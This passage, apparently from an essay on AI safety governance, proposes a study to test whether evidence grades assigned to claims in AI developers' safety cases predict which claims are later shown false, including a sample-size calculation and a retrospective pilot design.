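To test whether ratings predict anything, organisers would write down in advance what would show each claim to be false. The claim that a model cannot complete a certain cyberattack might count as false if anyone completed the attack with that version within 12 months. A follow-up team that had not seen the ratings would spend the same amount of time trying to disprove each claim, using stronger elicitation than the developer did. If the team spent more time on claims with low ratings, those claims would fail more often for that reason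 alone. Relevant incidents would count too. Catastrophes would be too rare to serve as the outcome, so the study would show whether ratings predict which claims fail, not which models cause mass deaths.

Suppose that 10% of claims rated high or moderate turn out to be false, compared with 30% of those rated low or very low. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

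7.84 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.2² ≈ 59

independent claims. After the correction for claims from the same case, the study needs about 180 in total, from 60 safety cases. One panel could rate the extra 120 in another 360 person-days. Organisers would have to include plenty of narrow claims about capabilities, because few broad claims about risk would earn a high or moderate rating. Telling low from very low would be much harder. If the failure rates were 30% and 40%, the study would need more than 1,000 claims.

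Few developers publish full safety cases, so many of the claims would have to come from system cards and risk reports. Organisers could run an early test by having panels rate documents from 2024 and 2025 using only the evidence available at the time. But human raters may remember what happened to those models, and a language model may have been trained on accounts of it. The early test would therefore mainly help find faults in the procedure before the full study.

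Before either version starts, organisers should publish a statement of which results would count against the method. If panels using GRADE agreed no better than panels relying on their own judgement, the extra work would be hard to justify. If the GRADE panels agreed well but highly rated claims failed as often as lower-rated ones, developers should stop using the grades to decide who gets access.
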